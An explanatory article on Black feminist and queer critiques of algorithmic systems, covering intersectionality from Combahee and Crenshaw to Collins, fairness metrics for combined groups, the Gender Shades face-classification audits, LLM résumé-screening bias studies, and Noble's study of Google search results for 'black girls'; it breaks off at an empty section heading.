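# Intersectional critiques of algorithmic oppression: Black feminist and queer arguments about data systems

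## What intersectionality and algorithmic fairness mean

Intersectional critiques of algorithmic oppression concern computer systems that use data to sort people, such as programs that rank job applicants, score defendants, match faces, or label people in photographs as men or women. Black feminist and queer scholars argue that these systems reproduce society's hierarchies of race, gender and sexuality, and that equalizing the statistics across groups leaves much of the harm in place. Intersectionality is the view that racism, sexism and other systems of power combine, so their joint effect can't be understood by looking at each one alone. It grew out of Black feminist politics and American employment law in the 1970s and 1980s. Algorithmic fairness, a branch of computer science, is newer. Its researchers turn ideas about equal treatment into quantities they can compute.

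### Intersectionality

The idea of intersectionality is older than the term. The Combahee River Collective was a group of Black feminist lesbians who began meeting in Boston in 1974 and named themselves after a Civil War raid in which Harriet Tubman helped free more than 700 enslaved people. Barbara Smith, Beverly Smith and Demita Frazier explained the group's principles in the *Combahee River Collective Statement* (1977). The group opposed racial, sexual, heterosexual and class oppression together because its members held that these systems interlock. They were socialists but doubted that a socialist revolution would free them unless it was also feminist and anti-racist.

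They concluded from their position that Black women could not be free until all of these systems had ended, so Black women's freedom would mean freedom for everyone else too. The inference is sound for the systems the members named, since they had no racial, sexual, heterosexual or class privilege to fall back on. It is less secure for someone whose main disadvantage is something else, such as disability.

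Kimberlé Crenshaw, a law professor, supplied the name twelve years later in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). She objected to what she called the single-axis framework, the habit of looking at attributes such as race or gender one at a time and never in combination. She found it in feminist theory, anti-racist politics and the courts, and her best-known example is a lawsuit against General Motors.

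According to the Eighth Circuit's 1977 appeal ruling in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*, the company's St. Louis plant employed one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. The plant employed some women, none of them Black, in the room where workers made seats and upholstery, but it kept all women off the assembly line, citing Missouri laws that limited their working hours. It then hired 6 Black women for hourly production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974 a recession cut the workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. The union contract required the plant to lay off the most recently hired workers first, and the janitor was the only Black woman who kept her job.

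The layoff rule mentioned neither race nor sex, but because it was based on date of hire, it extended the effects of the earlier exclusion. Emma DeGraffenreid first applied in 1968, was hired in June 1973, and lost her job seven months later. She and four other Black women sued under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), Judge Wangelin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against the Black women suing General Motors. He held that they could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both". He rejected the sex claim partly because General Motors had hired women before the Act took effect, but, as Crenshaw points out, those women were white. He sent the race claim towards a separate race case against the same employer, which defeated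 the purpose of suing as Black women. He also worried that combined claims would create new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Computer scientists who measure fairness for combined groups later faced the same difficulty in practice, because the number of groups multiplies as categories are combined.

The case is weaker evidence about the law as a whole than its fame suggests. The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept the lower court's reasoning, and after two new Supreme Court decisions it upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent part of the case back. Crenshaw notes that other courts did protect Black women as a distinct group. Her argument is narrower and harder to refute. She argues that judges treated Black women's claims as odd hybrids because they had taken white women's experience as the standard case of sex discrimination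 and Black men's as the standard case of race discrimination. She observes that white men who alleged reverse discrimination were also combining race and sex, and she had found no court that turned them away for it.

Her other two cases show the opposite problem, in which courts treated Black women as too different from other women or from Black men to represent them. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a Black woman who had not been promoted wanted to represent all women at the firm. The court refused because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, which left her with statistics on Black women alone. That group was so small that two more promotions would have brought it up to the expected number, and the judges declined to infer discrimination from such a slight gap. In *Payne v. Travenol*, two Black women proved racial discrimination across a pharmaceutical plant, but the court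 gave back pay only to Black women, on the theory that their interests conflicted with those of Black men.

Black women lost in St. Louis because the judge would not see them as different from white women, and elsewhere because judges saw them as too different to represent anyone else. Crenshaw denies that it is inconsistent to object to both kinds of ruling. She compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a person standing in the middle may be hit by a car from any direction, or by several at once. A Black woman may suffer what white women suffer, what Black men suffer, both together, or something that happens only to Black women. Crenshaw describes the remedy with a second image, a basement where people stand on one another's shoulders, with the most disadvantaged at the bottom. The people upstairs open a hatch for anyone who would be upstairs "but for" a single factor. Those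 at the top of the pile climb out, and the rest stay in the basement.

Two years later, in *Mapping the Margins*, Crenshaw (1991) extended the concept beyond the courtroom to violence against women of colour, and distinguished structural, political and representational intersectionality. Structural intersectionality concerns a person's circumstances. Many of the women she observed in Los Angeles shelters were poor or out of work, cared for children, and faced racial discrimination from employers and landlords, so a service that dealt only with the violent partner did not give them a way to leave. Political intersectionality concerns movements. Feminist and anti-racist campaigners had each marginalised the violence these women faced. Representational intersectionality concerns the images of women of colour in popular culture.

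Crenshaw described intersectionality as a provisional concept, not a "totalizing theory of identity", and thought others should extend it to class, sexual orientation and age. For a working method, she cited the legal scholar Mari Matsuda, who advised asking where the racism is in an apparent gender issue.

The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins shifted the focus from people who face several forms of oppression at once to how power is organized around them. In *Black Feminist Thought in the Matrix of Domination*, Collins (1990) rejected "additive" accounts, which start with gender and then add race, class and other burdens. She proposed a single "matrix of domination" in which everyone has some mixture of penalty and privilege. A white woman, for example, is disadvantaged by her gender but advantaged by her race. Few people are purely victims or purely oppressors in this account, which makes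 it less tidy than the Combahee members' idea that freeing those at the bottom would free everyone.

Collins first described levels of domination: personal life, the community and its culture, and institutions. Ten years later, in *Black Feminist Thought*, Collins (2000) reserved "intersectionality" for particular combinations of oppressions and "matrix of domination" for how a society organises them. She now identified four domains of power. The structural domain organises oppression through large institutions such as law, labour markets and housing. The disciplinary domain manages it through bureaucratic rules and surveillance. The hegemonic domain supplies the ideas that justify it, and the interpersonal domain is where people experience it day to day.

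Collins (2017), in *The Difference That Power Makes*, renamed the hegemonic domain "cultural" and illustrated all four with efforts to suppress Black and Latino votes in the 2016 American election:

- Structural: legal action to have voters declared ineligible.
- Disciplinary: moving a polling station into the sheriff's office.
- Cultural: false stories about widespread voter fraud.
- Interpersonal: encouraging white citizens to patrol the polls.

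She calls the scheme a heuristic and makes no causal claim for it. It can guide investigators on where to look, but they still need evidence to establish whether a particular system caused a particular harm.

### Classifiers and group fairness

A classifier is a program that assigns a person or item to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers usually begin with past cases whose categories they already know, such as earlier job applicants whom managers hired or rejected. They use these cases to train a model that turns a new applicant's data into a score. Someone then picks a threshold, and the program puts everyone above it in one category and everyone below it in the other. The training records reflect past hiring. If General Motors had trained a hiring program on records of the St. Louis plant's employees from before 1970, those records would have contained one Black woman, who worked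 as a janitor.

Classifiers make two kinds of mistake. A false positive puts a person into a category where they do not belong, such as when a face-matching program flags an innocent traveller as a wanted man. A false negative leaves out someone who does belong. The false positive rate is the share of people outside the category whom the program wrongly puts in it. If a fraud detector flags 10 of 200 honest claimants, its false positive rate is 5%, however many real fraudsters it catches. The category determines which mistake harms the person. Being wrongly flagged for fraud harms a claimant, but being wrongly rated as qualified by a hiring program may get an applicant a job.

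Group fairness requires a system's results or error rates to be roughly equal across groups. One version compares error rates, so that honest Black claimants and honest white claimants should face the same risk of being falsely flagged. To check this, an auditor must know the right answer for each person, which is often impossible in hiring because nobody learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Another version, demographic parity, compares only results and requires equal selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants who are selected. Because these rates don't take into account who deserved the job, an auditor can calculate them from the firm's own records but can't use them to tell whether the firm chose well.

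Equal error rates and equal selection rates can also conflict. Suppose 10% of one group and 20% of another belong in a category. A classifier that makes no mistakes has equal error rates, zero for both groups, but selects the second group at twice the rate of the first. Anyone who asks for a "fair" classifier therefore has to say which equality they mean.

They also have to say which groups. Take a firm with 1,000 applicants and 300 places:

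| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| White women | 400 | 140 | 35% |
| White men | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| All women | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| All men | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| All Black applicants | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All white applicants | 800 | 240 | 30% |

Separate audits of gender and race find that the firm selects 30% of women, men, Black applicants and white applicants. It therefore satisfies demographic parity for both gender and race, yet it selects only 10% of Black women. White women make up four fifths of the female applicants, so their 35% selection rate raises the average for women to 30%. Black men's 50% rate likewise raises the average for Black applicants to 30%. The St. Louis judge handled the sex claim in a similar way. Because General Motors had hired women before the Act took effect,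 he found no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to carry forward, overlooking the fact that almost none of those women were Black.

The table alone does not prove discrimination, since it contains nothing about qualifications or how the firm chose. It also does not settle the remedy. If the firm keeps 300 places and selects 30% of every combined group, Black women and white men gain 20 places each, while Black men and white women lose 20 each. This would satisfy a computer scientist who wants equal rates for combined groups, but someone drawing on Crenshaw or Collins would still want to know why the rates had differed and what the jobs were like.

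Much fairness research compares rates between groups and goes no further. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 AI fairness papers that cite work on intersectionality and found that they overwhelmingly reduced it to optimising fairness metrics over demographic subgroups. The papers that mentioned power mostly placed it within the process of building AI. The sample was small and came from a single Google Scholar search, and the reviewers judged the papers using guiding questions they wrote themselves, so the finding describes a tendency but gives no reliable proportion for the field. Ovalle and colleagues do not reject subgroup measures, but they want researchers to also ask how the inequality arose and who has the power to change it.

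### Queer as a stance, and three positions

"Queer" has two meanings in these debates. As an identity, it covers people who are not heterosexual and often trans people, whose gender differs from the sex assigned to them at birth. As a theoretical stance, it means suspicion of categories such as "man", "woman", "heterosexual" and "normal". Queer theorists treat these categories as products of history that institutions enforce, and they examine what happens to people who do not fit. For example, if an office's form offers only "male" and "female", a campaigner for queer people as a group might ask for a third box, while a queer theorist is more likely to ask why the office needs to record gender and what it does to people who leave the question blank.

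Three positions on data systems follow from these starting points. Some computer scientists keep the tools of group fairness and extend them to combined groups such as Black women. Lelia Marie Hampton, also a computer scientist, writes from Black feminism and uses the term "algorithmic oppression", which the information scholar Safiya Noble coined for automated systems that continue existing systems of domination. Os Keyes, a scholar of gender and technology, writes from the queer stance and objects to data systems that sort people into fixed categories.

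## Measuring fairness for combined groups

Researchers who measure fairness for combined groups argue that these measurements reveal problems that separate audits miss. The firm in the hiring example could have kept passing its audits for gender and for race for years. A figure for Black women gives applicants evidence to confront the firm with and gives the firm a specific fault to fix. Measuring also corrects guesses about which group fares worst, since that varies between systems. A company needs subgroup rates to know whom its system fails, though critics object that these rates leave out much of what Crenshaw and Collins meant by intersectionality.

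### Gender Shades

The best-known evidence concerns software that labels a photographed face male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three such commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese computer-vision company Face++. The products mislabelled up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Existing benchmarks, the fixed sets of examples on which developers compare systems, made such a gap easy to miss. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one widely used face benchmark, IJB-A, and 86.2% of another. The US government had released IJB-A as a geographically diverse collection, yet only 4.4% of the people in it were darker-skinned women. A program that misclassified all of those women and nobody else would still have scored 95.6%.

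Buolamwini and Gebru built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and the African and European populations are towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set and lighter-skinned men 30.3%. The sitters were cooperative and held steady poses, so error rates would probably have been higher on everyday photographs.

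"Gender Shades" sorted faces by skin type because racial categories cover many skin tones and differ between countries. A dermatologist graded the faces on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-type classification that doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. This coarse split reduced the effect of grades that were one step off. The scale is skewed towards light skin, since three of its six types fit people seen as white.

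All three products offered only the labels "male" and "female", and their documentation did not explain whether these meant gender identity or biological sex. Buolamwini and Gebru used the same two labels, assigning them from each politician's name, title and appearance. They called this a "reductionist view of gender" that does not address trans identities. Their error rates show how often the software disagreed with human observers, but give no information about non-binary people, for whom both labels are wrong.

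Error rates in the 2017 test were as follows:

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All darker-skinned | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 16.5% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 22.4% | 12.1% |

The Face++ row gives the clearest reason to combine attributes. The product did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group, but an auditor who looked only at skin type would have found a 16.5% error rate for darker-skinned people and concluded that it failed on dark skin. An audit by gender alone would have shown a failure on women, but not that the error rate for darker-skinned women was nearly six times the rate for lighter-skinned women.

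The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by repeating the analysis on the 437 South African politicians, whose portraits were of comparable quality and whose skin types varied widely. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women in that set, but mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women, so image quality is an unlikely explanation. The result doesn't prove that skin colour itself was the cause, because skin colour may correlate with face shape or with ways of presenting as a woman that were rare in the training photographs.

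Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Overall error had also fallen, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and lighter-skinned men did no worse than before. The strongest practical evidence in the case for measurement is that the companies repaired most of a serious fault within months of learning about it, without reducing accuracy for anyone else.

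Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women in the same test. The contrast suggests that publicity pushed the named companies to act, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. The named companies may also have tuned their products to the benchmark, which *Gender Shades* described in enough detail for them to rebuild.

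Results also depend on which answers an auditor counts. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only the answers that its software gave a confidence score above 99%, which removed many of the hard cases.

Gender labelling improved, but face recognition still had higher error rates for some groups than others. Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, tested 189 recognition algorithms. In one-to-one matching, the software mistook one person for another 10 to 100 times as often with African American and Asian faces as with white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rate of these errors.

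The 2018 and 2019 figures are old, and IBM left the face recognition market in 2020, so they don't indicate the error rates of products on sale today. The figures do show that commercial systems had large gaps in error rates between combined groups while their overall accuracy looked respectable.

### Language models that screen job applicants

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read job applications and recommend whom to interview. Auditors test them with a method that economists devised for human recruiters, submitting the same résumé under different names and comparing the answers. This lets them test the models without having to decide who deserved the job. A field experiment published in 2022 provides a baseline for human recruiters. The economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to large American employers and found that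 distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

Black men, not Black women, fared worst in a large test of OpenAI's GPT. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated that the model's biases could shift the probability of being hired for an entry-level job by 1 to 2 percentage points between otherwise similar candidates. They concluded that the model might reduce gender bias but would not necessarily remove racial bias. According to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), the version published in 2025 covered about 361,000 résumés, and the model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. An audit of race alone would have averaged Black men's scores with Black women's.

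Wilson and Caliskan found a different pattern on gender in 2024. They tested three embedding models, which turn résumés and job descriptions into lists of numbers and rank applicants by how closely the lists match. Keita and colleagues report that the models favored women's names in only 11.1% of comparisons.

The direction of the bias has also changed over time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to each applicant. They built 24,024 pairs of profiles for about 6,000 real job postings, and the profiles in each pair differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, and men 1.92 points more often than women. Each later model either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black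 applicants, by up to 3 points. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues provide good evidence that the direction of bias in a language model isn't fixed, but they report race and gender separately. They created profiles for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, then averaged across gender to measure the race gap and across race to measure the gender gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, the race gap was 0.14 points and the gender gap 0.11, both too small to distinguish from zero. The example firm passed these same two audits. Readers can't tell from the averages whether Black women, or any other combined group, did badly.

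Keita and colleagues tested combined groups by making twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, including several older ones such as GPT-3.5, estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In every model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men than for women, and men also had the higher average within each racial group. The effect of race varied between models and is harder to interpret, because when the researchers checked whether models could recognise the intended groups, the models identified the "white" résumés as white only 8% of the time.

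GPT-4o mini produced opposite results in the two 2026 audits. It called women back 1.85 points more often than men, but as an ordinary recruiter it estimated men's salaries $899 higher on average. The results differ partly because the callback test changed only names, while the salary test also changed pronouns and descriptions. The women's résumés contained phrases such as "people manager" and the men's "technical lead". When Keita and colleagues gave both genders the same descriptions on a sample of 300 résumés, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in some models. Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. Men and women describe themselves differently in real applications, so an audit that changes only the name may miss some of the disadvantage.

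Some gaps affect only one group in one type of job. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the ratings that several models gave to six race and gender groups with their ratings of the same résumés without names. The penalties varied by model, type of job and group. One model penalised only Black men, and only when they applied for human resources jobs. The finding is exploratory because the test did not correct for the large number of comparisons, some of which will look striking by chance. It still shows why an auditor who decides in advance to check one or two groups may check the wrong ones.

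The attributes that matter may not be the ones the law protects. *Fair Models in Credit* (Kim, Lessmann and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 100,000 small consumer loans in Spain and found that credit models could look fair at a general level but become less fair when gender, age, marital status, single parenthood and number of children were combined. The law does not protect single parenthood and number of children in the way it protects gender and age, so an auditor working from the legal list would not have looked at them.

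### Two formulas for combined groups

Once an auditor has a selection rate for every combined group, someone must decide how much inequality is too much. Computer scientists have proposed several formulas for this, and the two best known lead to very different conclusions about small groups.

A classifier can pass a fairness test for each attribute, such as race or gender, and still treat combined groups unequally. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) called this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing election districts to favour a party. In their example, a population is split evenly by race and gender, and a classifier accepts all Black men and white women and nobody else. It passes the tests for race and for gender, yet it rejects every Black woman and every white man. They found similar, less extreme gaps when they applied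 standard machine-learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, common fairness algorithms often satisfy the test for each attribute but leave substantial gaps between combined groups.

Demanding equality for every conceivable group would not work, because an auditor can always gather the people whom a classifier got wrong and call them a group. Kearns and colleagues restrict the demand to groups that a simple rule can define from protected attributes, such as "Black and female and over 60". For each such group they multiply two numbers:

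- the group's share of the population
- the gap between the group's selection rate and the overall rate

The system passes if the product stays below a chosen tolerance for every group. A second version of the test uses false positive rates instead of selection rates.

In the hiring example, Black women are 100 of 1,000 applicants. The firm selects 10% of them and 30% of applicants overall, so their score is their share of applicants times the gap in selection rates, or 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. White men are 400 of the applicants, and the firm selects 25% of them, so their score is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. Black men and white women also score 0.02. The scores are equal because the formula in effect counts misallocated places, and each group has 20 too many or too few out of 1,000 applicants. This is a reasonable way to measure total inequality, but under it a Black woman's 10% chance of selection counts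 as no worse than a white man's 25% chance.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object to weighting a disparity by the size of the group. Their example is a system that accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, the Kearns score is 0.175. If it is 1% of the population, the score falls to about 0.007, although each member of the minority still has a 10% chance of acceptance. They argue that a definition inspired by intersectionality should protect minorities in particular.

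Their alternative, differential fairness, compares groups directly, regardless of size. For any two combined groups and any outcome, one group's probability of that outcome divided by the other's must lie between e<sup>−ε</sup> and e<sup>ε</sup>, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) measures the unfairness. Perfect equality gives a ratio of 1 and an ε of 0. In the hiring example, the largest ratio is 5, between Black men (50% hired) and Black women (10%), so ε = ln 5 ≈ 1.61. The largest ratio for rejection, 90% to 50%, is smaller and doesn't affect ε.

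Foulds and colleagues modelled their measure on the 80% rule, a US federal guideline under which a selection rate below four fifths of a more favoured group's rate is evidence of discrimination. A ratio of exactly four fifths corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. The firm's ε of 1.61 is far higher, even though its ratios for race alone and gender alone are exactly 1.

If their formula holds for all the combined groups, it also holds for each single attribute. The selection rate for women is an average of the rates for Black women and white women, so it must lie between them, and two averages can never be further apart than the highest and lowest rates that went into them. But the formula can hold for each single attribute and still fail for the combined groups, as the example of the firm shows.

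Because the formula uses ratios, it exaggerates differences between rare outcomes. A firm that hires 0.5% of one group and 0.1% of another also scores 1.61, although the gap affects only four people in a thousand. Foulds and colleagues accept that the weighted approach has an ethical defence too, since reducing unfairness for a large group may do more good in total than reducing it for a small one. Which formula is better depends on whether an auditor cares more about how many people a system harms or how badly it harms each of them.

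Neither calculation of selection rates considers qualifications. Foulds and colleagues defend this by arguing that poverty, racism and similar pressures already shape the differences in recorded merit, so a perfectly accurate prediction can carry an earlier injustice forward. They assume that underlying potential does not differ much between groups. For readers who find this assumption too strong, they offer a variant that measures only the unfairness an algorithm adds to what was already in its data. If past hiring favoured one group by a ratio of 4 and the new system favours it by 5, the system has added ln 5 − ln 4 ≈ 0.22.

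Finding the worst-off group is also difficult. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so an auditor who combines many attributes cannot list every group by hand. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is equivalent to a familiar machine-learning problem, in which the auditor trains a second program to predict the first program's decisions from protected attributes alone. If knowing people's race, sex and age makes the predictions noticeably better, some group defined by those attributes is being treated differently, and the second program's rule describes that group. No known method solves this problem quickly in every case, but ordinary learning techniques often work well on real data.

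The search for unfairly treated groups can also be used to train fairer classifiers. One program, the Learner, proposes a classifier that makes few mistakes. Another, the Auditor, finds the group for which the fairness rule fails most badly. The Learner is penalized for that failure and tries again, and the two repeat these steps until the Auditor finds no failure larger than a set tolerance. In a trial on crime data with 18 protected attributes, this method produced classifiers that had nearly equal false positive rates across a very large family of groups and still predicted better than giving everyone the same label.

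### When groups are too small to measure

The growing number of groups that worried the St. Louis judge is a real problem for statisticians, because each added attribute leaves fewer people in each group. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count the groups in a plausible European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a person is cis, along with three gender categories, 9 ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups, without including age. An audit of 10,000 people would average fewer than four people per group.

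Rates for very small groups mean little. If a group has one member, the system's accuracy for that group is either 0% or 100%. The problem arises even when a large dataset is divided by only a few attributes. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) divided a standard set of US census records by gender, race and whether a person was American. The typical group had 172 people, but the smallest had five.

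Kearns and colleagues weight each gap by group size partly because nobody can estimate a tiny group's rate reliably. This weighting leaves small groups unprotected. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that with a tolerance of 0.01, the formula can never flag a group that makes up less than 1% of the population. A system could be wrong about every member of the group and right about everyone else and still pass, because a gap can't be larger than 1 and the weighted gap would therefore stay below 0.01.

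They also argue that the weighting discourages companies from collecting data. Suppose a system is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for one minority, a gap of 0.7. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, its score is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the company collects more records and the minority's share rises to 20%, the score becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 (the paper misprints this as .014). With a tolerance of 0.05, the company would pass the audit before collecting the extra data and fail it afterwards, even though the accuracy gap was the same both times.

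This second criticism is less damaging than the first. Kearns and colleagues define a group's weight as its share of the population, not its share of a company's records. An auditor who takes the weights from a census can therefore collect as many extra records about a minority as needed without changing its weight. Census weights don't help a group that is a small share of the population, though, because its weight is still small.

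Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests that deal with uncertainty openly. Both replace the demand for equal treatment with a minimum standard, such as 70% accuracy for every group, and both calculate a margin of error around each group's measured accuracy. They differ in who gets the benefit of the doubt:

- The optimist's test presumes that the system meets the standard for everyone. The system fails only if some group's accuracy is below the standard even after the auditor adds the margin of error.
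- The pessimist's test presumes that the system falls short for someone. The system passes only if every group's accuracy is above the standard even after the auditor subtracts the margin of error.

The margin of error is 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n), where m is the group's measured accuracy and n is the number of people in it. For a group of 25 people with 60% accuracy, the margin is about 16 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 44% to 76%. If the standard is 70%, the optimistic test would pass the system because the top of that range is above the standard, and the pessimistic test would fail it because the bottom is below. With 1,000 people the margin shrinks to 2.5 points, and both tests would fail the system.

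The choice between the tests is ethical. A company that uses the optimist's test has a reason not to learn more about small groups, because more data can only expose hidden failures. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this incentive and tested whether it mattered in practice by training models on growing portions of 18 standard datasets. Scores on the optimist's test generally rose with more data because the models improved. The pessimist's test puts the burden of proof on the company, which suits decisions where mistakes do serious harm, but it would fail almost any system in an audit with 2,592 groups.

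A minimum standard also permits large inequalities above the minimum. In *Gender Shades*, IBM's 2017 gender classifier correctly classified 65.3% of roughly 270 darker-skinned women, with a margin of error of just under 5 points. The optimist could certify it against any standard up to about 70%, and the pessimist up to about 61%, regardless of its 99.7% accuracy for lighter-skinned men. Himmelreich and colleagues chose this deliberately because they think fairness means everyone having enough. Anyone who objects to the inequality itself would want to combine their tests with a comparison between groups.

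Their simple version also ignores the effect of running many tests at once, which they take up separately. A 5% chance of a false alarm in each of 2,592 tests would produce about 130 false alarms, even if the system exactly met the standard for every group. In 2023 the statisticians Cherian and Candès addressed this by resampling the audit data many times to estimate how far the results for all groups might move by chance. Their method gives bounds that hold for many groups at the same time. In 2022 Molina and Loiseau instead allowed a small, limited number of people to face a larger disparity. Himmelreich and colleagues criticise that solution because it abandons equality for the very people the audit might be meant to protect.

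Foulds and colleagues take another approach, estimating a small group's selection rate partly from data on the larger groups that share each of its attributes. If the records contain only five foreign-born Indigenous women, the estimate for them starts from the separate effects of being a woman, being Indigenous and being foreign-born, and moves away from that starting point as evidence about the group itself accumulates. On census and criminal justice data, such models predicted new cases slightly better than raw rates did. But the starting point assumes that the separate effects add up, which Collins rejected when she argued against additive accounts of oppression. The estimate depends more on this assumption when an auditor has less data about the combined group.

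More data would reduce that dependence, but the data has to come from people. IBM built a new, more diverse collection of faces to correct the weaknesses that *Gender Shades* had exposed. The photographs came from users of the website Flickr who had never agreed to help train face recognition software.

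## The Black feminist argument about algorithmic oppression

IBM collected its new photographs because it accepted one diagnosis from *Gender Shades*, that companies had trained their software on too few dark faces. Black feminist scholars of technology ask why those faces were missing, and why a company felt free to collect strangers' photographs. They argue that racism and sexism shape what data exists, who builds systems from it, who profits and who suffers from the errors, so repairing one fault does not remove its source. Safiya Noble made this argument about search engines. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin applied it to technologies that companies sell as fair, and Lelia Marie Hampton used it to criticize the field of algorithmic fairness itself.

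### Noble's searches for "black girls"

Noble (2018) recalls in *Algorithms of Oppression* that a friend told her in 2009 to see what happened when she Googled "black girls". The results shocked her, but she took them for an aberration. She tried again while looking for something to do with her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins, who were sitting nearby, and got a page full of pornography. The book gives two dates for this second search, autumn 2010 and spring 2011. Her exactly dated screenshots are better evidence than the anecdote.

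In *Google Search*, an article published before the book, Noble (2013) reports that five of the first ten results on September 18, 2011 were pornographic or sexualised, although the query contained no sexual words. Three of the ten were blogs about the lives of Black women and girls, and one belonged to a British rock band of white men. All the advertisements beside the results were sexual.

Noble studied the page through critical discourse analysis, a method that the linguist Norman Fairclough developed. The analyst describes the words, images and layout, works out how people produce and read them, and then explains them by the social relations around them. To describe the page, Noble counted words. An excerpt from her book in Time lists "sugary" twice and "teen", "porn star" and "hard-core" once each. To explain the words, she turned to the "Jezebel" stereotype of Black women as sexually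 insatiable. American law under slavery treated Black women as property and did not recognise them as victims of rape, and the stereotype excused the owners who assaulted them.

This method suits a question about what the page meant, but it can't establish how many people saw such pages or which part of Google's system produced them. Noble repeated the search at least once a month until 2016, which makes a temporary error unlikely. She also warned readers that they would be reading a historical study. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of studies that test algorithms from the outside, counts her study among the earliest and most important audits of discrimination in search.

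Search results depend on the search company's choices as well as on what people look for. In 2013 a United Nations campaign printed Google's suggested endings for phrases such as "women should", including "stay at home" and "be slaves", over the mouths of women of colour as evidence of public attitudes. Noble objected that this blamed the users and left out the company. Google said in 2013 that it ranked pages by more than 200 factors, and its employees choose those factors. Website owners pay specialists to raise their ranking, and advertisers pay to appear beside particular words. When a doctored picture of Michelle Obama as a monkey appeared in Google's image results in 2009, the company posted a disclaimer and moved the picture down the page, so it could evidently intervene.

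Her other reply does not depend on how Google works. Even if clicks alone decided the results, people looking for pornography would outnumber Black girls looking for themselves, and the larger group would determine what a search for the smaller group's name brings up. Someone who wants pornography can add "porn" to the search, but a girl looking for a club or a magazine has no such simple way to exclude it.

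Noble's reply argues convincingly that Google is responsible for the page, but it doesn't settle what caused the results. LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, told the investigative news outlet The Markup (2020) that Google was reflecting the internet, where pornography companies had produced more material that Google could associate with "Black girls" than anyone writing for Black girls had. Noble told The Markup that she had found many Black communities online that search engines did not seem to pick up. Both could be right, and outsiders would need Google's index and ranking code to measure how much of the result each explanation accounts for.

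### What Google changed, and whether the results were glitches

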